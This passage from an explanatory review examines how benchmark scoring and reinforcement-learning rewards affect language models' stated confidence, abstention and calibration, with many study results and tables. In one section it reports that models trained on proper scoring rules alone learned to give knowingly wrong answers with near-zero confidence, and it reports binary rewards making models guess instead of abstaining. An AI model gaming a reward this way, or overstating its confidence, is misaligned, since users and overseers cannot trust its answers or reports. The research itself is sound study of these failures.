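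Rankings also provide little evidence of whether models are calibrated, since the order might not change if every model overstated its confidence by 20 points. The alternative schemes mostly added information about behaviour. Most models expressed high confidence on ARC and MMLU and lower confidence on SuperGPQA, which shows some sensitivity to difficulty. GPT models rarely abstained or reported low confidence, Command-R+ abstained more than any other model on all three exams, and Llama 3.1 models tended not to cross out options.

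The researchers also compared the rankings with LLM Arena, where users vote for the reply they prefer. Answering until correct often matched those votes best. On ARC, in a comparison limited to GPT and open models, its correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.86, against 0.79 for accuracy. But the scheme also increased the median input on SuperGPQA from about 1,600 tokens to about 45,700. User preferences are also not evidence of calibration, since users may like a confident reply that is wrong.

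#### Using the full set of option probabilities

Another approach keeps the ordinary question and records more of the response. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the probabilities that 189 models gave to every option on 31,554 questions. Their statistical model estimates each language model's ability separately from its "sharpness", or how strongly it concentrates probability on its most probable options.

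On the glucose question, tripling the model's logits would change its probabilities from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to about 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. It would still choose the same letter, but if the original probabilities were calibrated, its expected Brier loss would rise from 0.70 to about 0.78.

Fei and colleagues found that knowing which wrong option a model preferred roughly doubled the information each question gave about its ability. Model rankings based on wrong answers alone correlated at 0.943 with rankings based on all answers. Single-letter scoring therefore discards useful evidence about what models know as well as how sure they are. Fei and colleagues' method has the same limits as option-likelihood scoring.

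### The calibration error of Humanity's Last Exam

The calibration measure published with Humanity's Last Exam is based on the confidence each model states. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for the exam, calls it an important metric.

The exam uses root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. It resembles ECE, but squares each group's gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps count for more. With the gaps of 10, 20 and 20 points in the earlier example, it is

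$$\sqrt{0.4 \times 10^2 + 0.4 \times 20^2 + 0.2 \times 20^2} \approx 16.7,$$

compared with an ECE of 16. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these results from Scale AI, dated 18 February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | ~96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | ~80% |
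| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | ~81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | ~91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | ~89% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | ~84% |

The last column gives the upper limit on average confidence. It is the sum of the two columns before it, because average confidence cannot exceed accuracy by more than the RMS error. Models with 4% and 32% accuracy have almost the same upper limit. As with SimpleQA, better models may have lower calibration errors mainly because more of their answers are right. The figures predate the leading models of late 2026, including Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

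Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. According to the same article, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, and the exam's team partly confirmed this. If 30% of the keys were wrong, a chemist who gave only true answers with 100% confidence would appear 30 points overconfident.

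Scale Labs says that a well-calibrated model's average confidence should be similar to its accuracy. A model can pass this test and still be poorly calibrated, because overconfidence on some questions can offset underconfidence on others. Even a perfectly calibrated model may give mostly false answers, like the earlier one that was right 40% of the time and always stated 40% confidence.

In a milder case from the published results, Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower calibration error than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but failed to give the right answer to about 1,640 questions, compared with about 1,350 for Gemini.

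Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues show how much calibration can improve while the answers stay the same. They used some of the SimpleQA questions to measure how often each model was right at each level of stated confidence, then adjusted its confidence on the other questions to match. For GPT-4o-mini, ECE fell from 88.6% to 3.6%. The model still got only about 9% of SimpleQA right, but users could now see from the adjusted confidence how little to trust its answers.

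### A score based on decisions

Confidence figures are useful if they help someone decide which answers to rely on. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues designed the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) to measure this. It applies the earlier rule for error penalties, with 1 for a right answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, but averages over all thresholds t instead of setting one:

1. The model gives an answer and its confidence s.
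2. For each threshold from 0 to 1, the scorer counts the model as answering if s is at least t, and as abstaining otherwise.
3. The scorer averages the resulting points over all thresholds, with equal weight for each.

A right answer earns s, because the model "answers" at every threshold up to s. A wrong answer earns

$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s),$$

which is negative and falls without limit as s approaches 100%. A single wrong answer with 100% confidence would ruin any average, so the definition requires confidence below that.

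Honest confidence is again the best policy. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is

$$ps + (1-p)\bigl[s + \ln(1-s)\bigr] = s + (1-p)\ln(1-s).$$

Its slope is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is positive when s is below p and negative when s is above it. The score therefore peaks at s = p. For the glucose answer, with a 40% chance of being right, the expected scores are:

| Stated confidence | Expected BAS |
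|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.09 |
| 70% | −0.02 |
| 97% | −1.13 |

Overstating confidence by 30 points lowers the score about twice as much as understating it by 30. The Brier score for a single answer penalizes both errors equally. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues defend the difference by arguing that excessive caution is often safer than a confident error.

A model that always reported zero confidence would score 0. On SimpleQA, all 12 models did worse than that, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini. On MedQA, they all scored between 0.39 and 0.76. On AIME, they ranged from −6.52 for Phi-4 to 0.57 for GPT-oss-120b.

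BAS can distinguish between models with nearly equal ECEs. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and the medium-sized Mistral model had ECEs of 68.1% and 68.8%, but BAS scores of −2.97 and −1.26. More of Llama's wrong answers had confidence close to 100%. ECE gives little indication that a user who relied only on Llama's most confident answers would have been badly misled.

For GPT-4o-mini, correcting the confidence figures as described above raised BAS from −3.86 to 0.001. Its confidence was no longer harmful but was hardly more useful than always abstaining, because the model answered so few questions correctly.

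BAS has two limits as a test of abstention. The scorer decides when the model "abstains", so a model with excellent confidence figures could score well and still answer every question in practice. BAS also gives every threshold equal weight, although Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues allow other weights. A company whose product gives medical advice, for example, might care only about thresholds above 90%.

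### Committing to one answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues came close to testing whether committing to one answer makes a model too sure of it, which is a separate question from whether a list helps or hurts. They showed six open models MMLU questions, each with an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In one version the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and in the other as part of the user's message.

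Models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points when the researchers used the probability of the word "true", 18.1 when models stated a percentage and 26.8 when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". ECE was worse by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points respectively. Moving the answer to the user's message is therefore a simple way to get more accurate confidence figures.

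The researchers presented all four options for each question in turn rather than letting the models choose, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. A model that reported 100% confidence every time would therefore have had an ECE of 0.75. The experiment shows that models report higher confidence in an answer when the conversation attributes it to them, but it does not show that choosing an answer raises their confidence.

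Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues came closer to testing that. They compared their usual prompt, which asked for one answer and a confidence figure, with one that asked for three candidate answers and a probability for each. They then scored only the most probable candidate. BAS on SimpleQA improved for all five models they tested:

| Model | One answer | Three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −0.25 |
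| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.42 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.50 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.66 | −0.22 |

ECE also improved, while accuracy hardly changed. This is the best evidence here that a single-answer response mode raises stated confidence, since the questions and models were the same. Part of the effect may be arithmetic, because a model that has to divide 100% among three candidates has only 5% left for the other two if it gives 95% to the first. All five models still scored below zero, so naming alternatives reduced their overconfidence but didn't remove it.

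Asking models about effort or ability instead of confidence may also help. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on several scales. The confidence ratings were persistently too high. Ratings of the effort a task took were less optimistic, and ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence ratings did. The models therefore had some information about their likely errors that their confidence ratings did not capture.

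## Whether right-or-wrong training makes models overconfident

Training that rewards only right answers makes models abstain less and state confidence close to 100%. The evidence that it creates their overconfidence is weaker, because the models tested were already far too confident before training. On the tasks used for training, the gap between confidence and accuracy often shrank because accuracy rose more than confidence. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

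### Three routes from a score to a model

A right-or-wrong score can affect how a model behaves in three ways:

- **Training data:** developers train a model on a benchmark's questions.
- **Reward:** developers train it with a binary reward, which is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for everything else.
- **Selection:** developers compare several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest accuracy.

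Benchmark questions end up in training sets. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used a collection of 40,307 competition problems that includes questions from Omni-MATH, one of the ten evaluations surveyed earlier. But training on benchmark questions doesn't by itself harm calibration. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained one model on the same benchmark tasks with different methods, and one method cut the model's expected calibration error (ECE) to about a fifth of its original value.

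Researchers have direct experimental evidence for the effects of a binary reward, because they have changed the reward and measured what happened. The effect of selection is inferred, because published results can show which version of a model a developer would keep if accuracy were the only criterion, but not how developers actually choose.

### How a binary reward acts on a guess

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of reply that earn a reward. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model answers the same question several times, and the software compares each reply's reward with the average for the group. Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times:

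| Reply | Number | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The update makes the right answer more likely, even if the model guessed it by luck. It makes "I don't know" and each wrong reply less likely by the same amount. If none of the eight replies is right, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore directly discourages abstaining only on questions the model sometimes gets right, though this can change its behaviour on other questions.

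A binary reward also favours concentrating probability on one answer. On the glucose question, suppose the four options have a 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of being right. A model that gives each answer that often earns an average of

$$0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30,$$

while one that always answers A earns 0.40. An accuracy score based only on the likeliest option would treat these two models alike. During training, however, the software samples replies, so spreading probability over several answers loses reward. Xie and colleagues contrast this with training a model to predict text, where the best policy is to match the frequencies in the data.

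The same problem arises when a model judges its own answer. Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being right, and training rewards a correct "yes" or "no" to the question "Is this answer correct?" Saying "yes" every time earns 0.6 on average, while saying it 60% of the time earns 0.52. So the reward pushes the probability of "yes" towards 100% when the chance of being right is above half, and towards zero when it is below.

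A stated percentage is different because a binary reward, like accuracy scoring, ignores it. The reward is the same whether the model states its confidence honestly or exaggerates it, so only an experiment can show how training affects the percentage.

### Fewer refusals after training

Song and colleagues tested the effect on abstention. They trained four models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, on the competition problems with a binary reward. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The researchers then gave the models problems with no definite answer. They had made many of these by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter ordinary problems.

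In one original problem, someone writes down consecutive whole numbers beginning with 1 and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The altered version leaves out "beginning with 1". After training, one model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 does leave the right average, but the altered problem has other solutions, including 7.

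Refusal rates fell for all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. Song and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table gives refusal rates after the original training and after this change. SelfAware is a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

| Model | Altered competition problems | Other unanswerable maths | SelfAware |
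|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

This is good evidence that the reward and the choice of problems together control how often a model refuses. The smallest model hardly changed on the mathematics problems, so the remedy may work only for models that can recognise when a problem lacks information.

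The models may have learned to expect an answer because every problem in the original training set was supposed to have one, so the result doesn't establish that binary rewards teach models to hide their ignorance. The remedy rewards models for recognizing that a question's answer "cannot be determined", but a model that didn't know how to solve an answerable problem still earned nothing for admitting it. All five answerable test sets were mathematical or scientific, so they can't show whether the models also became too reluctant to answer ordinary factual questions.

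The remedy also lowered accuracy on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions by 3 to 10 percentage points, although the changes on most other tests were smaller. Some training examples may have been faulty, since the researchers judged only 87% of a sample of o3-mini's alterations to be correct.

### Higher confidence but often a smaller gap

The best-known early comparison of calibration before and after post-training comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a set of MMLU questions, but the post-training that turned it into an assistant made it less well calibrated. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites the report as evidence that models trained by reinforcement learning are overconfident. But GPT-4's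 post-training relied on human feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a binary reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, came closer to isolating it. They took Qwen2.5-7B before any assistant training and gave it a binary reward on HotpotQA, a test in which the model combines facts from several passages. They had removed some of the relevant passages from many questions. Before and after training, they asked the model to state its confidence, both on HotpotQA and on six other tests:

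| | Right: before → after | ECE: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Average of six other tests | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |

Calibration improved on HotpotQA, the task used for training, and got worse on the other tests. Adding ECE to accuracy, as before, gives a rough average confidence of 93% before training and nearly 100% afterwards in both rows. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy even though confidence also rose. Accuracy barely changed on the other tests, so the rise in confidence widened the gap.

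Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in a different model, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. They trained it separately on four sets of questions, two mathematical (BigMath and DeepMath-103K) and two based on HotpotQA. In HotpotQA-Modified, they removed two passages at random from each question. The next table gives average confidence, calculated from their accuracy and bias figures.

| Training and test set | Right | Average confidence | ECE |
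|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 25% → 67% | 95% → 99% | 0.70 → 0.32 |
| DeepMath-103K | 16% → 42% | 93% → 99% | 0.76 → 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 44% → 66% | 90% → 99% | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| HotpotQA-Modified | 28% → 42% | 81% → 97% | 0.53 → 0.55 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell on three of the four datasets, although confidence rose on all of them. Some of this apparent improvement came from the model learning to answer in the required format. With different formatting instructions, the untrained model got 56% of BigMath right instead of 25%, and its ECE was 0.39.

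Stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Before training, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one between 57% and 65% of the time, counting ties as half. After training, this fell to between 50% and 53%, where 50% is chance.

A binary reward ignores the stated confidence percentage, so something else must have raised it. One plausible reason is that the update makes the whole reply more likely, including the percentage. Right answers came with slightly higher percentages before training, so rewarding them would also make high percentages more common.

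#### A claim that its own figures only partly support

Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning induces overconfidence, but their experiment is a weak test of this. They trained Qwen3-4B on seven benchmark tasks using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce given answers, GRPO trains it with a reward, and DPO teaches it to prefer better replies to worse ones. They measured confidence from the model's token probabilities. The last column of the table gives the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

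| Training | Right | ECE | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, although the abstract claims they made confidence less reliable. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to higher accuracy, which closed part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. That is plausible for GRPO, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. But Alibaba, the model's developer, had already trained it with GRPO. The experiment therefore tests the effect of more reinforcement learning, and cannot show how well calibrated the model was before the first round.

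It does provide good evidence that supervised training can repair calibration. The training examples included judgements of whether an answer was right, and the model learned to predict those judgements under a proper scoring rule.

In a further test, software looked up documents for a trivia question whenever the original model's confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%, so very few answers had confidence between those levels. After supervised fine-tuning, the share ranged from 1.6% to 83.5%. A reward for correct yes-or-no judgements would produce the original pattern, but the test doesn't establish that it did.

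#### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

Some overconfidence may come from the algorithm that applies the reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) argue in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO makes models overconfident about outcomes that are partly random. The usual version of GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which can bias training even when the reward favors calibrated probabilities.

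Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 80%. Under the logarithmic score, raising a forecast by one percentage point gains about 0.0125 if the event happens and loses about 0.05 if it doesn't. The expected gain and loss cancel:

$$0.8 \times 0.0125 - 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.$$

Dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss the same size. Because the event happens four times out of five, the updates then push the forecast up. Tan and colleagues left out this division, and their models still became nearly certain of every answer under a binary reward. The division can therefore add to overconfidence, but overconfidence can occur without it.

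### Adding a reward for honest confidence

If a binary reward leaves confidence uncorrected, adding a term for calibration should correct it. Damani and colleagues tested this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and its confidence q, and its reward is

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2,$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier loss. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

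$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model scores highest by stating its confidence honestly, which gives an average score of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right. On the glucose question, answering A with 40% confidence scores 0.16 on average, and answering B with 30% confidence scores 0.09. Answering A with 97% confidence scores about −0.16.

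On HotpotQA, RLCR had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the binary reward, and its accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. On the six other tests, its ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46, and its accuracy was slightly higher. The better calibration carried over only partly to these unfamiliar tasks, where stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points.

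Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison on their four sets. The model and the questions were the same, and only the reward differed:

| Set | Right: binary / with Brier term | ECE: binary / with Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% / 66.8% | 0.32 / 0.02 |
| DeepMath-103K | 42.4% / 40.6% | 0.57 / 0.05 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% / 65.0% | 0.33 / 0.12 |
| HotpotQA-Modified | 42.0% / 41.7% | 0.55 / 0.06 |

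These results are the strongest evidence that the shape of the reward affects calibration. They show that models can learn much better calibrated confidence with only a small loss of accuracy, and that they don't learn this from a binary reward. They don't show that the binary reward caused all of the remaining calibration error, because the model was badly overconfident at the start.

The averages also hide some errors. With the Brier term, the model's confidence on BigMath was about 9 points too low on easy questions and 19 points too high on hard ones. It had learned the right average confidence better than it had learned to recognise hard questions.

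#### A link to error penalties

Tan and colleagues prove that rewards of this kind are closely related to the penalties proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A penalty of t/(1 − t) suits one confidence threshold t. Averaging over all thresholds, with weights w(t), gives rewards for right and wrong answers with stated confidence c:

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

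With any positive weights, the optimal policy is to give the best available answer and report confidence honestly, provided the first integral is finite. Equal weights give the Behavioral Alignment Score described earlier. The weights w(t) = 2(1 − t) give the RLCR reward, which is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. RLCR therefore puts less weight on high thresholds, where confident errors carry the largest penalty.

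Training may not find the optimal policy. With equal weights, ECE on DeepMath-103K was only 0.03, but accuracy was 26%, compared with 42% under the binary reward.

### Rewards that teach a model to answer wrongly

Removing the reward for being right has a much worse effect. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with the logarithmic score alone, and its accuracy fell to 0.01% or less on all four sets. Training with the Brier score alone had the same result. Both are proper scoring rules. ECE was almost perfect, at about 0.005, because the model was nearly always wrong and had almost no confidence in its answers.

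A proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence in whatever answer the model gives, and the model can choose an answer that is easy to be honest about. If it answers the glucose question with A and an honest 40%, it has an expected logarithmic score of

$$0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.6\ln 0.6 \approx -0.67.$$

A model can score almost 0, the highest possible score, by giving a wrong answer and reporting confidence close to zero. Some of the trained model's replies were just "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

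Adding a point for a right answer prevents this only if the point is large enough compared with the calibration term. The next table gives the expected reward for answering A and honestly stating 40% confidence. A knowingly wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under every rule.

| Reward | Honest answer at 40% | An honest attempt pays when |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 0.40 | there is any chance of being right |
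| Right answer plus Brier term (RLCR) | 0.16 | there is any chance of being right |
| Right answer plus double Brier term | −0.08 | the chance is above 50% |
| Right answer plus logarithmic term | −0.27 | the chance is above about 65% |
| Brier term alone | −0.24 | never |
| Logarithmic term alone | −0.67 | never |

The double Brier term should therefore make a model give up on its harder questions. Compared with the binary reward, it lowered accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 42% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On DeepMath-103K, accuracy fell to zero at every level of difficulty, but on BigMath it hardly changed. Tan and colleagues leave open when a model will learn this strategy.

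A calibration score alone is a worse training target than a binary reward, because a model can get a perfect score without answering anything correctly. Adding the calibration score to a reward for correct answers avoids this problem, as long as the calibration term isn't too large.

### Adding a penalty for errors

Training with a penalty for errors directly tests the claim about abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues, who found that stating a penalty in the prompt had little effect on most models, also trained models with one. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer earned minus the penalty. In the earlier group of eight replies, a penalty of 1 makes the average reward −0.375. "I don't know" is then 0.375 above the average instead of 0.25 below it, so the update makes it more likely.

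Their main experiment used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles, once for each penalty. The other training settings were the same, apart from small adjustments in the run without a penalty.

- **With no penalty**, the model almost never abstained and got around 15% of the puzzles wrong.
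- **With penalties of 1, 2 and 5**, it got fewer than 2% wrong. It abstained on about 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones.
- **With a penalty of 10**, it got fewer than 1% wrong. Partway through training it declined 97% of the easy puzzles, but that share later fell to about 10%.
- **With a penalty of 20**, it declined everything.

Declining every puzzle was a failure of training, even with a penalty of 20 for each error. When the researchers rescored the model trained with a penalty of 10 using a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, whereas a model that never answers scores zero.

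The researchers then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the outcomes per 100 problems and the resulting scores under penalties of 1 and 10. The approximate figures were calculated from the others.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
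| 0 | ~88.6 | 11.4 | ~0 | ~77 | ~−25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | ~6 | ~81 | ~25 |
| 10 | ~62.9 | 2.75 | 34.4 | ~60 | ~35 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors, and the model lost about one right answer per hundred problems. A penalty of 10 gave a much worse trade-off, with about three right answers lost for each error avoided, which only makes sense when an error does a lot of harm.

The prompts allowed "I don't know" in every run, including the one with no penalty. The experiments therefore show that permission to abstain isn't enough to make models abstain when the reward treats abstentions and errors alike. The results also fit AbstentionBench, which Mohamadi and colleagues cite as finding that right-or-wrong training reduces abstention. They are weaker evidence about calibration, because a penalty tests it only at one confidence threshold.

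Mohamadi and colleagues also compared their method with RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence. They withheld the RLCR model's answers when its stated confidence fell below the threshold. The two methods did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and training with a penalty did better when errors were penalised. However, that training requires a separate model for each penalty. When the researchers trained a single model to adjust to a penalty given in the prompt, it adjusted in the right direction but only weakly. Stated confidence is more flexible, because users can each apply their own threshold to it.

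### What choosing by accuracy would do

These results also suggest which models a developer would keep if they selected for accuracy alone. On MATH, they would choose the model trained without a penalty, which is about one point more accurate, and reject the one that makes almost half as many errors. They would also usually reject Song and colleagues' remedy for lost refusals, because it lowered accuracy on most tests.

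Selecting models by accuracy has no such consistent effect on calibration. Of the rewards Tan and colleagues tried, the binary reward had the highest accuracy on HotpotQA and tied for first on HotpotQA-Modified. On BigMath and DeepMath-103K, the most accurate models were trained with a calibration term and had ECEs of 0.04 and 0.06. Most of the differences in accuracy between the successful rewards were small enough that chance could determine which one scored highest.

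Choosing models by headline accuracy would thus tend to remove those that abstain, but would only sometimes favour badly calibrated ones. Developers also look at other measures, including the net scores and hallucination rates described earlier, so the effect of selection could be weaker than this comparison suggests.

### Other causes of overconfidence

Overconfidence also exists before any right-or-wrong training. The Qwen2.5-7B model that Damani and colleagues started with had no assistant training, yet its average confidence was about 93% on tests where it got 40% to 53% right. Kadavath and colleagues found that pretrained models' answer-letter probabilities were well calibrated. The two findings are compatible because a model can have sensible probabilities and still report them inaccurately.

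Pretraining also explains some of the false statements themselves. Kalai and colleagues trace many errors to this stage, when a model learns to predict text, and argue that later training doesn't remove them because models have an incentive to guess. On their account, right-or-wrong scoring mainly preserves an existing fault. The experiments on stated confidence fit this view fairly well, since the binary reward added between 4 and 16 points to confidence that was already above 80%.

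Human preferences are another possible cause. Many developers train models on people's comparisons of replies, often using a reward model, which learns to predict which reply people would prefer. If raters prefer a confident tone, or reward models score it higher, the model learns to sound confident even when nobody marks its answers right or wrong. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tests changes to preference training. Its adjusted version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, slightly lowered stated confidence. On TruthfulQA, the ordinary model tended to give ratings of 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the adjusted model tended to give 9. An adjusted version of DPO had a larger effect and spread the ratings more widely. Preference training therefore affects confidence too, and it could have contributed to the change in GPT-4.

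Users' dislike of refusals could also discourage models from abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues note that training on human preferences can treat an abstention as unhelpful. A developer that scored every benchmark with an error penalty would still face this pressure from users. None of these experiments compares its strength with that of the pressure from benchmarks.

Tests of recent commercial models suggest that training can also reduce overconfidence. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers and asked them to match each one to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. Random matching would get a third right on average.

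| Model | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Lee cites Xie and colleagues for the theory that reward training induces overconfidence, but Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 points and DeepSeek V4 overconfident by 65. Most of that difference comes from accuracy, and three texts on one topic are weak evidence of how these models behave in general. From OpenAI's GPT-4o to its GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy rose by 38 points while average confidence fell by 22, and only the newer model ever declined to guess. Lee considers this consistent with deliberate training for calibration and abstention, though the study includes no information about how OpenAI trained either model.
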